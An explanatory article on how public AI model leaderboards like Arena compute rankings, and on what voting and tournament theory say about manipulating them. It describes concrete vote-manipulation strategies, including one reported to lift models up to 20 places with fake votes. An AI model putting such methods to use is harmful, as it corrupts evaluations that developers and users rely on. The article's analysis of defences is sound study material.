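# How AI model leaderboards can be manipulated, and which ranking rules resist it

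## How votes become a ranking, and who gains from changing it

An AI model leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models, usually the language models behind chatbots. Some leaderboards score each model on a fixed set of test questions. Others rank models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two models answer it anonymously, and the visitor picks the answer they prefer. Platforms that rank models this way are called arenas. The largest is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company. It was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena.

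*Chatbot Arena* (2024), an early paper on the platform, argues for voting because developers can train a model on a fixed test, whereas users of an open website bring fresh questions that resemble real use. But this means that interested parties supply the data. Anyone can vote, the companies and laboratories that make the models (the providers) choose what to enter, and whoever runs the site (the operator) decides how to count the votes. How far any of them can change a model's rank depends on the steps between a vote and the published list.

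### One battle, from prompt to vote

In a battle, a user enters a prompt, Arena's software draws two models, and the user votes on their answers, which appear side by side. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts toward the ranking only if the user cast it while the models were anonymous, and the software draws a new pair after every vote, even within the same chat.

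In March 2026, Arena began converting 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly drawn models as an experiment. The resulting votes began to count toward the rankings in May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Users cast these votes in the middle of a conversation, and the prompts are longer and harder on average.

LMArena leaves some votes out of the ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filters that thin out heavily repeated prompts, discard conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, and remove users with statistically odd voting patterns. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the list, under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Providers can test unreleased models under codenames and get the results privately.

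### From votes to scores

What remains is a table of who beat whom and how often. Arena turns it into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every entrant a single number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths, so two equally strong models each win half the time. Adding the same constant to every strength leaves these chances unchanged, so the operator has to fix the overall level by convention.

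Nobody observes the strengths. The standard method for estimating them is maximum likelihood: choose the strengths under which the recorded votes would have been most probable. In practice a computer maximises the sum, over every ordered pair of models i and j, of

(number of times i beat j) × log P(i beats j)

At the best fit, the slope of that sum is zero, which means that each model's expected number of wins, given the fitted strengths, equals the number of battles it actually won.

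In an example with three models and 100 votes for each pair, A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 60 to 40, and A beats C by only 55 to 45. The total wins are 115 for A, 100 for B and 85 for C. The best-fitting strengths are about 0.20 for A, 0 for B and −0.20 for C, which puts the models in the same order as their total wins.

| Pair | Votes | Chance of the first model winning, as fitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
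| A against B | 60–40 | 55% |
| B against C | 60–40 | 55% |
| A against C | 55–45 | 60% |

The fit misses the result of every pair by about five points because one number per model can't reproduce all three results. If A beats B 60–40 and B beats C 60–40, those numbers would imply that A beats C about 69% of the time, but voters preferred A only 55% of the time. The fit does preserve each model's total wins. A's expected wins are 55 + 60 = 115, exactly its real total.

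Arenas then convert strengths to the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

score = (400 / ln 10) × strength + constant ≈ 173.7 × strength + constant

On this scale A leads B by about 35 points and C by about 70.

The first version of the arena used the Elo system itself, and the two are easy to confuse because the scale is the same. Online Elo updates the ratings after every battle. The winner takes points from the loser, in proportion to how surprising the win was:

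new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a step size that the operator picks. Under online Elo, the order of the votes matters, and a manipulator would do best to vote last. If two models start at 1000 with K = 32, the model that wins first rises to 1016 and its rival falls to 984. If the rival then wins, as a slight underdog, it gains about 17.5 points and finishes ahead, 1001.5 to 998.5. Bradley-Terry would give the two models equal ratings.

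The operators, then a research group called LMSYS, switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that this gave much more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals. The method counts old and new votes equally because it assumes that a model does not change over time.

Arena's current fit also corrects for two biases found in votes from converted chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the organisation that had produced the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena added a variable for each bias to separate its effect from the model's strength. On some leaderboards, it corrects for the style of an answer in the same way.

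### The Borda count underneath

The fitted order matched total wins because Bradley-Terry ranks models exactly as the Borda count does whenever every pair has the same number of votes. The Borda count is an old voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters prefer it to the others. In its usual form, each voter ranks all n candidates and gives n points to the first, n − 1 to the second and so on. In an arena, where each vote compares two models, a model's Borda score is the sum of its win rates against each opponent.

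The proof assumes that every pair of models has s votes. At the best fit, a model's wins equal s times the sum of its fitted chances of beating each of the other models. Adding s imaginary battles of each model against itself, half of them won, raises every total by s/2, so the order stays the same. Each total is now s times the sum of the model's fitted chances against the same full set of models, and that sum always rises with the model's strength. A model with more wins therefore has a higher fitted strength, and vice versa.

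*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) bases its attacks on the link between Bradley-Terry and Borda, which it credits to Siththaranjan and colleagues. Voting theorists have long known how to manipulate a Borda count, so Fleisig and colleagues expected the same methods to work on AI leaderboards.

The equivalence can fail when some pairs meet more often than others. If the percentages in the example stay the same but B and C meet only ten times, with B winning six, their scores depend almost entirely on how they did against A, where C took 45 votes and B only 40. The fit then puts C about 18 points above B, although B still beats C and no voter has changed their mind. Since July 2025, Arena has tried to prevent this by weighting battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear, which brings the fit closer to the equal-votes case. The weights also make each vote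 on a rarely drawn pair count for more, and LMArena acknowledged that they widen the confidence intervals. The correction terms for style and position move the ranking slightly further from a Borda count, so the published ranking is best treated as an approximate one.

Voting theory has a different standard for who should win, the Condorcet winner, which is a candidate that beats every other candidate head to head. In the first example that is A, which also has the most total wins. But suppose A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, while B beats C by 90 to 10. A is still the Condorcet winner, but B has 139 total wins, compared with 102 for A and 59 for C. Both Borda and Bradley-Terry rank B first because of its large margin over C, even though C has no part in the contest between A and B.

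If voters behaved as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, this conflict would vanish with enough votes, because the strongest model would beat every other model and also lead the totals. But Fleisig and colleagues found in Arena's public data that win rates vary a lot by language and subject, so a single strength per model can't fully describe the voters.

The influence of third parties also makes false votes attractive. In the 100-vote example, some voters might prefer C to B and B to A. If 16 of them vote for A over B against their own opinion, B drops from 100 wins to 84 and C takes second place with 85, even though no vote on C has changed. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by acting against their true preferences or ability. Bradley-Terry is not strategy-proof, but theorems from voting theory show that few usable alternatives are.

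### How close the field is

Sixteen votes out of 300 is a lot, and a real arena collects far more. But its models are also much closer together. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, report that the first-ranked model on Arena beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. On the Elo scale that is

400 × log10(0.58 / 0.42) ≈ 56 points

First and twentieth place are nineteen ranks apart, so the average gap between adjacent models is just under three points. With that lead, a model would win 50.4% of its battles against the next one down. Someone who read answers from both models all day would struggle to say which was ahead.

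Hays and colleagues put the number of votes at tens to hundreds per pair of models, and thousands to tens of thousands per model. If two models have 10,000 battles each, spread evenly over opponents of similar strength, the usual formula for sampling error gives a 95% margin of about ten points either way on the gap between their scores. That is more than three times the average step between ranks, so chance alone can reorder the top of the list. A modest amount of interference can also reorder it. If 1% of a model's 10,000 battles turned from losses into wins, its score would rise by about seven points, enough to move it up two places when scores are that close.

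Arena publishes this uncertainty as a confidence interval around each score. It used to compute the intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the votes at random many times and recalculating the scores each time. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation. Arena derives a "rank spread" for each model from these intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. For example, a model at 1500 ± 8 counts as behind a rival at 1512 ± 3, whose interval starts at 1509, but may or may not be behind one at 1505 ± 5.

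The raw rank, shown next to the spread, is based on score alone and allows no ties. A provider can therefore advertise "number one" even when the spread shows that its lead is meaningless. The intervals account only for chance variation in which votes came in. They don't protect against false votes, which move the score and, because they add data, tend to narrow the interval.

### Voters, providers and the operator

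Voters control the prompt and the vote, and Arena invites them to submit as many of both as they like. Most of them presumably want a good answer and have nothing to gain from the result. A few may work for a provider, own a stake in one or be fans. Such a voter wants to raise one model's rank. To help this target model, the voter has to work out which anonymous answer came from which model, or find prompts on which the target tends to win.

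Providers have more to gain from changing the ranking and more ways to do it. They train the models, decide which versions to enter, and can test several unreleased variants before choosing one to publish. Hays and colleagues describe providers' incentives simply, by treating the leaderboard as many leaderboards, such as those for all models, open-weight models (which anyone can download), and models below a certain price. A provider places some value on each and gains it only if one of its models ranks first there. This would explain why OpenAI entered open-weight models in 2025 that had no chance of outranking its own flagship.

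Assuming that only first place matters is a simplification, since second place surely has some value too. But if a provider is rewarded for its best result rather than its average, it can benefit from random error by submitting more entries, because each one is another chance at a high score. According to Fleisig and colleagues, a high rank can bring publicity, funding, users and eventually revenue.

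The operator can change nearly everything else. It sets the conditions of entry, the chance that two models are paired, the filters, the weights and when old models are retired. It wants people to trust and visit the leaderboard, and it now also has a large business to protect. In January 2026 LMArena reported 50 million votes and more than 400 model evaluations. The Next Web (2026) called its leaderboard "the de facto scorecard for frontier AI models". *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised the money in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, and that its annualised revenue had passed $100 million.

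Part of that money comes from the companies Arena ranks, because it sells evaluations to model laboratories as well as to other businesses. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove that Arena is biased. Arena has a strong reason to stay honest, since laboratories would have little use for rankings that nobody believed.

Outsiders can check some of LMArena's work. The company has published the code that computes the scores and releases a sample of its votes. According to the January announcement, the sample contained 145,000 battles, about 0.3% of the 50 million votes the company reported. That is enough to test the method and simulate attacks on it, as Fleisig and colleagues did with an earlier release, but not enough to recompute the published ranking.

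## What voting theory proves about rules that cannot be gamed

In the earlier example with three models and 100 votes for each pair, 16 voters moved C from third place to second by voting against their own opinion about A and B. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, has many theorems about whether a better rule could remove the incentive to vote this way. Most find that it can't, but one of the exceptions applies to a system much like an arena.

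The theorems assume that every voter ranks a fixed list of candidates, rather than judging individual battles. A rule then turns these rankings into a winner or an overall order.

### Arrow's theorem and irrelevant alternatives

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known impossibility result in 1951. It concerns rules that produce an overall order, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives his conditions:

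- Unrestricted domain: the rule can handle any combination of ballots.
- Social ordering: the result is always an order, never a cycle with A above B, B above C and C above A.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers A to B, the rule puts A above B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose preferences always prevail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two against each other.

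With at least two voters and three candidates, no rule meets all five.

The Borda count fails the last condition. Suppose three voters rank four models, and each ballot gives 3 points to the first model, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last. Voter 1 ranks them A, B, C, D, voter 2 ranks them B, A, C, D, and voter 3 ranks them B, A, D, C. Voter 1 then moves B to the bottom and submits A, C, D, B.

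| Model | Points, honest ballots | Points after voter 1 moves B to last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 2 |

The winner changes from B to A, even though every voter ranks A and B in the same order as before and two of the three prefer B. Voter 1 changed only the positions of C and D.

Fleisig and colleagues measured the same failure in a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They compared the order of the remaining models with and without the battles of one model family, such as the Claude models. Including a family moved some of the other models by one to four places. Part of this movement was noise from having fewer votes when a family was left out, but removing the same number of random battles did not account for all of it.

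An arena could hardly satisfy independence in practice, because it would have to order any two models by their direct battles alone. Hays and colleagues put those at tens to hundreds per pair. If one model beats another 50.4% of the time, about the average edge between neighbours near the top, it would take roughly 60,000 direct battles for its lead to exceed the usual margin of error. Bradley-Terry needs far fewer because it also uses both models' results against everyone else, which is also why a vote between B and C can affect A. Some rules satisfy a weaker condition, independence of clones, which only requires that copies of a candidate make no difference to the others.

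### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow's theorem says nothing about lying. But in the example, voter 1 likes A best, and the false ballot made A win. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that nearly every rule is open to this kind of manipulation. The exact statement appears in a later paper by Gibbard (1977), *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. Any rule that picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance has at least one of three defects:

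- some voter can gain by misreporting their preferences in at least one situation;
- some voter always gets their first choice among the possible winners;
- at most two candidates can ever win.

The proof is short if one accepts the Muller-Satterthwaite theorem, as *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2024) does. A rule is strongly monotonic if a winner X keeps winning whenever voters change their ballots without moving any candidate from below X to above X. If one voter changes their ballot and the winner under a strategy-proof rule changes from X to Y, the old ballot must have ranked X above Y. Otherwise, a voter with those true preferences would gain by submitting the new ballot instead. The new ballot must likewise rank Y above X, or a voter with those true preferences would gain by submitting the old one. Y has therefore moved from below X to above X, so every strategy-proof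 rule is strongly monotonic. By the Muller-Satterthwaite theorem, every strongly monotonic rule is a dictatorship when there are three or more candidates, all of whom can win.

Under the theorem, a rule is manipulable if one voter could gain by misreporting their preferences in one possible election, however unlikely. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often manipulation would work. Similar theorems cover competitors who lose matches on purpose.

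One way to prevent gaming is to restrict which ballots can occur. In the example, B is the Condorcet winner, so a rule that always chose the Condorcet winner would still have chosen B despite voter 1's lie. More generally, a voter who prefers X to the Condorcet winner W already ranks X above W, so changing their ballot cannot stop W from beating X. If every set of ballots that could occur had a Condorcet winner, choosing it would be strategy-proof. *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (2023) extends this result to rules that use chance. The economists Dasgupta and Maskin show that majority rule is the only rule that is strategy-proof, even against groups, and satisfies independence and a few fairness conditions in every setting where any rule can.

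This result holds only when the votes contain no cycles, and real votes may contain them. Even if honest votes contained none, a group of voters could create one by lying so that W loses to some third candidate. The operator would then need a second rule to break the cycle, and the group could try to manipulate that rule.

### From ballots to battles

A visitor to an arena compares two answers at a time and never ranks 300 models. For a single pair of models, this solves the problem of strategic voting, because voting for the model you like less can only help that model. Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025) point out in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff* that, with two candidates and an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only strategy-proof rule that treats all voters alike and both candidates alike.

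This would still hold if an arena published only a table of head-to-head majorities. Storcken's *Strategy-proof preference rules* considers rules whose output may contain cycles, and voters who want as many pairs as possible to come out their way. Leaving aside rules that fix some of the results in advance, the strategy-proof rules are exactly those that settle each pair by its own separate vote. A vote on B against C then affects only one cell of the table.

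But people want a ranked list, and to produce one the operator has to reconcile all the cells. A vote between B and C then also affects A's place, so A's fans again have a reason to vote against whichever of the two is A's closer rival.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that voters submit full rankings, which Arena's visitors don't do, but Gibbard's original result covers any procedure in which people choose actions and the outcome follows without chance. If we take the pairs that Arena's software drew as given, the top model depends only on how people voted. More than two models could come first and no visitor is a dictator, so there must be situations in which the best vote depends on what other people do. This conclusion is slightly weaker than the one about ranked ballots, because it doesn't imply that anyone has to vote for the answer they like less.

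Other differences between an arena and an election matter more in practice. The theorems assume that voters know the candidates, whereas a manipulator in an arena first has to work out which model wrote which answer, and this helps the operator. But the theorems cover a single voter with a single ballot, and visitors to an arena can vote as often as they like. Theorists treat resistance to fake identities as a separate problem.

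Strategy-proofness also defines an honest vote by the voter's preferences about the result, not by their judgment of the answers. Someone who wants A to come first and votes for A in every battle is honest in this sense, even when A's answer was plainly worse. A strategy-proof rule would remove this voter's incentive to vote falsely in battles between A's rivals, but not in A's own battles.

### A ranking instead of a winner

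The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that choose a single winner, but a leaderboard publishes a full ranking. This could in principle make lying less attractive, since a lie that improves one part of the ranking for a voter may make another part worse. To check whether it does, we first have to define when a voter prefers one published ranking to another.

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) uses the Kemeny distance, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. It assumes that a voter prefers the published ranking that disagrees with their own on fewer pairs. Under this assumption, the Kemeny rule, which publishes the ranking with the smallest total distance to all the ballots, is strategy-proof for up to three candidates, given suitable tie-breaking. In the three-model example, the 16 false votes would not have changed the rule's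 ranking, because a majority preferred A to B with or without them.

The positive results do not extend to four candidates. In one of Lederer's examples, one of five voters swaps their first two choices and gets a ranking that agrees with their true preferences on three of the six pairs instead of two. The main theorem covers every rule that treats all voters alike and puts X above Y whenever every voter does. No such rule is strategy-proof if there are five or more candidates and an even number of voters, or four candidates and a number of voters divisible by four. For odd numbers of voters and at least five candidates, Lederer proves the same result under a slightly stronger condition, that X finishes above Y whenever all but one voter prefer it.

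For five candidates and two voters, a program encoded all the requirements as one logical formula with about 59 million clauses, and a solver showed in under a minute that no voting rule meets them all. The human-readable version of that argument is more than 20 pages long, so the proof checker Isabelle verified the whole theorem.

Lederer also measured how much a voter can gain by lying. The measure counts the pairs on which the voter agrees with the published ranking, and divides the count after the lie by the count before it. For the Borda count and every other rule that gives points by position, this ratio has no upper limit, because a voter who agrees with no pair in the honest result can sometimes gain agreement on some pairs by lying. The 16 voters' own order, for example, was C, B, A, the exact reverse of the honest result, A, B, C. Their lie changed the result to A, C, B, which matches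 their order on one pair by placing C above B.

The least manipulable rule in Lederer's comparison orders candidates by the worst position that any voter gives them. It limits the ratio to m − 2 for m candidates, which is still 298 for 300 models. It would also be a terrible rule for an open website, because a single hostile voter could send any model to the bottom by ranking it last.

How severe these limits are depends on what voters are assumed to want. The Kemeny rule always meets a weaker standard, under which no voter can misreport their preferences to produce a ranking that falls between the honest result and their own order. Real manipulators probably don't judge a ranking by counting the pairs it orders differently from their own. If a provider cares only about first place, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies. Others care about every position but more about the top ones, and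 Lederer leaves open whether any weighting of this kind allows a good strategy-proof rule.

### Leaving the result to chance

The 1973 theorem does not cover rules that use chance, so Gibbard's 1977 paper deals with those. Under such a rule, the ballots determine each candidate's probability of winning, and a random draw picks the winner. Gibbard calls the rule strategy-proof if voters can never raise their expected utility by lying about their preferences, however strongly or weakly they prefer one candidate to another.

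He gives two simple examples. One is to put all the ballots in a hat, draw one and elect its first choice. If yours is drawn, you want it to name your real favourite, and if it isn't, your ballot has no effect. The other is to draw two candidates from a hat and hold a majority vote between them. Lying about that pair can only help the one you like less.

Gibbard then proved that every strategy-proof rule is a random mixture of rules that each either depend on only one voter's ballot or allow only two possible winners. If the rule must also never elect a candidate whom everyone ranks below some other candidate, the only option left is to pick a voter at random, possibly with unequal chances, and elect that voter's top choice. Gibbard described his own examples of strategy-proof rules as unattractive.

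Two years later, Barbera (1979), in *Majority and positional voting in a probabilistic framework*, identified which of these mixtures treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. Each such rule mixes two kinds of lottery, as Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) restate the result in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*. In the first, a candidate's chance of winning depends on where voters rank it. In the second, that chance depends on how many voters prefer the candidate to each rival.

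The Borda count fits both descriptions, so electing each candidate with a probability proportional to its Borda score is strategy-proof, although electing the candidate with the highest score is not. The same is true of the Copeland score, which counts the rivals a candidate beats by majority, with half a point for a tie. Drawing two candidates at random and holding a majority vote between them elects each candidate with a probability proportional to its Copeland score.

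Here are the winning chances in the four-model example:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice on a random ballot | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Copeland lottery | 33% | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| Borda lottery | 39% | 44% | 11% | 6% |
| Borda lottery after voter 1's lie | 39% | 33% | 17% | 11% |

The lie that made A win under the ordinary Borda count no longer helps voter 1. A's chance stays at 7 in 18. The chance of B, voter 1's second choice, falls by 2 in 18, and that probability goes to C and D, which voter 1 likes less. In a lottery of this kind, swapping two neighbours on a ballot moves probability only between those two, so every step away from the true order makes the lottery worse for the voter.

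An arena already comes close to this. Another way to run the Borda lottery is to draw two candidates at random, then draw one voter and elect whichever of the two that voter prefers, which is how a battle works. With equally many votes on every pair, the operator could pick one recorded vote at random and declare the model that won it the overall winner. In the three-model example, A, B and C would win with chances of 115, 100 and 85 in 300. The 16 false votes would leave C's chance unchanged and move 16 of the 300 chances from B to A, the model those voters like least. A single battle therefore gives nobody a reason to lie, and the incentive arises only when the operator adds the battles up.

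The drawback is that weak candidates sometimes win. All three voters rank C and D below both A and B, yet the Borda lottery elects C or D a sixth of the time. The problem gets much worse with more candidates. Brandt and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a chance above 2/m, where m is the number of candidates. The Copeland lottery reaches that limit. Fleisig and colleagues put the live leaderboard at about 300 models, so under the Copeland lottery a model that beat all the others would come first in about one draw in 150.

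*Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?* (Procaccia, 2010) compares the winner's average Borda score with the highest score of any candidate. Picking a candidate uniformly at random, without using the votes, achieves at least half the highest score on average, and with many candidates no strategy-proof rule can guarantee much more. With few candidates, the lotteries do better. In the four-model case, the Borda lottery averages about 6.6 points out of a best possible 8, while a uniform random pick averages 4.5. Procaccia also notes that a candidate who loses to every other can never win the Copeland lottery. He concedes that his results hardly get around the theorem.

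An operator cannot keep the lottery's resistance to manipulation by publishing each model's chances and skipping the draw. Sorting models by their chances in the Borda lottery gives the Borda ranking, so anyone who cares about positions on that list has the same reason to lie as under the ordinary Borda rule.

### Making lies hard to find

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested a different defence. Even if a profitable lie exists, a rule might make it too hard to compute. Procaccia recounts that researchers then showed that manipulation is NP-hard under a variety of rules, which means that no known method finds a successful lie quickly in every case. These rules include the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidate round by round and passes on their votes.

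A lone voter faces no such obstacle under the Borda count. The 1989 paper gives a quick method that works for this rule. The voter puts their favourite first, then fills each remaining place with any candidate who can take those points without matching or passing the favourite's total. In the four-model example, A has 7 points once voter 1 puts it first. B already has 6 from the other two ballots, so even the 1 point for third place would bring it level with A. C and D can take second and third place without reaching 7, so B goes last. This is the false ballot from before, and finding it took three additions.

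Manipulation is harder when voters have to coordinate. In 2011 two research teams independently proved that manipulating a Borda count is NP-hard even for just two voters who have to coordinate their ballots. A campaign against a leaderboard would involve many votes, but this result doesn't guarantee protection, because NP-hardness describes only the worst case. Some elections will defeat every known fast method, but most could still be easy to manipulate, and Procaccia cites a series of papers arguing that they usually are.

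A manipulator can also succeed without finding the best possible lie. Fleisig and colleagues tested this on Arena's data by adding up to 10,000 false votes, about a tenth of the total. One method recalculated the ranking for both possible votes in every battle and chose the vote that helped the target model more. It raised models by up to 20 places. A simpler method, which needed no recalculation, voted for the target whenever it appeared and otherwise for the worse of the two models. It raised models by up to 15 places.

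## Losing on purpose and fixing matches

Entrants can distort a ranking, just as voters can. A competitor may lose a match on purpose because the rules reward the loss, and two competitors may arrange a result that helps one more than it hurts the other. Most of the known cases come from sport. Tournament theorists have worked out which formats encourage this behaviour and how far a better rule can prevent it.

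### How a tournament can reward losing

At the 2012 London Olympics, the women's badminton doubles began with groups of four teams. The best two in each group went on to a knockout stage, where their positions depended on their group results. *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg, 2016) recounts that an upset in one group left one of the world's best teams with a low seed. Some teams that had already qualified for the knockout then wanted to finish lower in their own groups, to meet that team as late as possible. Four of them tried to lose, and officials disqualified all four.

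A rule is monotone if an entrant never gains by losing a match it could have won. A plain knockout is monotone because the loser is eliminated. A plain league is too, because a loss only lowers the loser's total and raises a rival's. The Olympic format combined the two and was not monotone. Second place in the group was enough to advance, so a loss did little harm, and it also changed the next opponent. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Marc Pauly which shows, in essence, that the group stage causes the problem and that no change to the second stage can fix it.

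Qualification rules can have a similar flaw. Suppose the top three teams in a football league qualify for an international competition, as does the winner of the national cup. Team B beat team A in the cup final. If B also qualifies through the league, its cup place passes to A. A plays B on the last day of the season. A can no longer finish in the top three, and B needs a win to finish third, so A can qualify only by losing.

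The flaw would vanish if the vacant place went to the fourth team in the league. *Misaligned incentives in sports* (2024) summarises a theorem by Dagaev and Sonin that a qualification system with one league and at least one knockout rewards losing in some situation unless vacant places are always filled from the league. If two or more leagues award places, such a situation always exists. *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems* (2018) reports that the rules for Europe's second-tier club competition, the Europa League, had this flaw until 2015, and those for the Champions League had it from 2016 to 2019.

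These situations are real but often rare. *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* (2021) calculated how often they could arise in the European qualifiers for the 2022 World Cup. In 0.8% of possible outcomes, Slovenia would have done better by losing to Hungary. A few restrictions on which teams could share a group removed nearly all the incentive to lose.

Teams in the NBA, the North American basketball league, have a much stronger incentive to lose. The league's annual draft gives weak teams a better chance of signing the best young players, so a team with no hope of a title may choose to lose, which is known as tanking. Bellus (2026) reports in *How will the new NBA lottery rules affect tanking and team totals?* that the Utah Jazz were fined $500,000 and the Indiana Pacers $100,000 for "overt tanking" last season. The league has since changed the lottery that sets the draft order, and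 Sports Illustrated's *The NBA’s New Anti-Tanking Rules, Explained* (2026) describes the change as an attempt to give the worst teams a reason to win.

### Bradley-Terry never rewards a loss

A leaderboard that ranks models by plain Bradley-Terry scores does not have this problem. The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

Suppose one vote changes so that A beats B instead of losing. A now has one more win, B has one fewer, and every other model's total is unchanged. After the refit, the model whose strength has risen most has kept or increased its lead over every other model, so its expected wins can't have fallen. That rules out B, whose wins fell. If the model is some third model C, every model C has met must have risen by the same amount, or C's expected wins would now exceed its unchanged total. The same must then be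 true of those models' opponents, and of their opponents in turn. If battles connect all the models, this chain eventually reaches A or B, and B is already ruled out. A has therefore risen at least as much as every other model, so none can have overtaken it.

*Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) proves the same for a wide class of models that use curves other than the logistic one. It credits the simpler Bradley-Terry case to *Paired comparisons analysis* (González-Díaz, Hendrickx and Lohmann, 2014), which compared several ranking methods on a list of desirable properties and found Bradley-Terry among the best.

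*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to comparisons that record how strongly someone preferred one option. It also shows that the effect of a single comparison is limited if the fit includes a prior, an initial assumption that pulls all strengths towards the average. Without a prior there is no such limit, because a model that has never lost gets an infinite strength and one loss can make it finite.

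The proof does not cover the variables that Arena adds to correct for position and style. Changing a vote can also change the estimated size of those biases, which then affects every model's score. This doesn't show that Arena's ranking ever rewards a loss, but the proof for the plain model can't rule it out. According to *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025), many widely used methods of learning from comparisons lack the guarantee that a loss can't raise a score.

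Monotonicity also doesn't prevent match-fixing between partners. A model can't improve its own position by losing, but its loss can help the model that beats it, and the same person may have an interest in both models.

### Why some pair can always gain

The best-known match in which both teams benefited from the same result is West Germany against Austria at the 1982 World Cup. Two teams from their group would advance. Algeria had finished its matches with two wins and a loss, Austria had won both of its matches, and West Germany had won one and lost one. West Germany needed a win to advance, and Austria needed to avoid a heavy defeat. After West Germany scored early, both teams more or less stopped playing. West Germany's narrow win meant that both advanced and Algeria was eliminated. Nobody formally investigated the match. The last two matches in each group are now played at the same time,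 so that teams know less about which result would suit them.

Theorists studying such deals usually assume that every pair of entrants plays once. A rule then picks a winner based on all the results, possibly by lottery. The rule's collusion bound is the largest increase in a group's joint chance of winning that its members can achieve by fixing matches among themselves.

The Copeland lottery achieves a bound of zero by giving the title to the winner of a single match drawn at random. If the draw picks a match between two partners, one of them takes the title whatever the result, so they have no reason to fix it. But in a large field, even an unbeaten entrant rarely wins this lottery. Schvartzman, Weinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, remark that it is hard to imagine a successful sporting event that gives an undefeated team no prize.

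Schneider and colleagues therefore require that a Condorcet winner always takes the title. Under that condition, the bound for pairs can't be lower than 1/3. The proof needs only three entrants:

- A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.
- Let a, b and c be their chances of winning under some rule. These add up to 1.
- The joint chances of the three pairs are a + b, b + c and c + a. Each entrant appears in two pairs, so the three joint chances add up to 2.
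- At least one pair therefore has a joint chance of 2/3 or less.
- Reversing the match within any pair creates a Condorcet winner. If A loses to B on purpose, for example, B has beaten both of the others and must win.
- The pair's joint chance rises from at most 2/3 to 1, a gain of at least 1/3.

More entrants don't help, because the same argument works if A, B and C each beat all the others.

The cycle also lets a pair multiply its joint chance by at least 3/2, since that chance rises from at most 2/3 to 1. Limiting this factor demands more of a rule than limiting the increase, because it also protects against pairs that start with almost no chance. An additive bound of 1/3 would let two weak entrants raise their joint chance from zero to 1/3, while a bound on the factor would keep it at zero.

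### Random knockouts

Schneider and colleagues prove that an ordinary knockout reaches the additive limit of 1/3 if the organiser puts the entrants into the bracket at random, adding byes if their number isn't a power of two. The winners of each round then play each other until one is left.

The proof compares brackets. Suppose B would beat A but agrees to lose. This matters only in a bracket where they meet, and the pair can gain only if B would not have won the title anyway. In any such bracket, some later opponent K would beat B. Two changes each turn it into a bracket where the deal gains nothing:

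- Swap A's part of the bracket with K's. B now meets K before it can meet A, and loses.
- Swap B's part with K's. If B now meets A, no later opponent can beat B, so B would win the title without the deal.

The second swap needs some further exchanges so that no two original brackets lead to the same new one. Each bracket in which the deal helps then corresponds to two in which it doesn't, so the deal helps in at most a third of all brackets.

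A known bracket gives far less protection. If A and B know that they will meet in the semi-final and that only A would win the final, the deal raises the chance that one of them wins the tournament from zero to one. Schneider and colleagues therefore suggest announcing the bracket as late as possible.

*Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* (Ding and Weinberg, 2021) introduced another rule with the same bound, Randomized Death Match. It draws two entrants at random, eliminates the loser of their match, and repeats this until one entrant is left. In the three-way cycle, each entrant wins a third of the time. For instance, if A and B are drawn first, A beats B and then loses to C.

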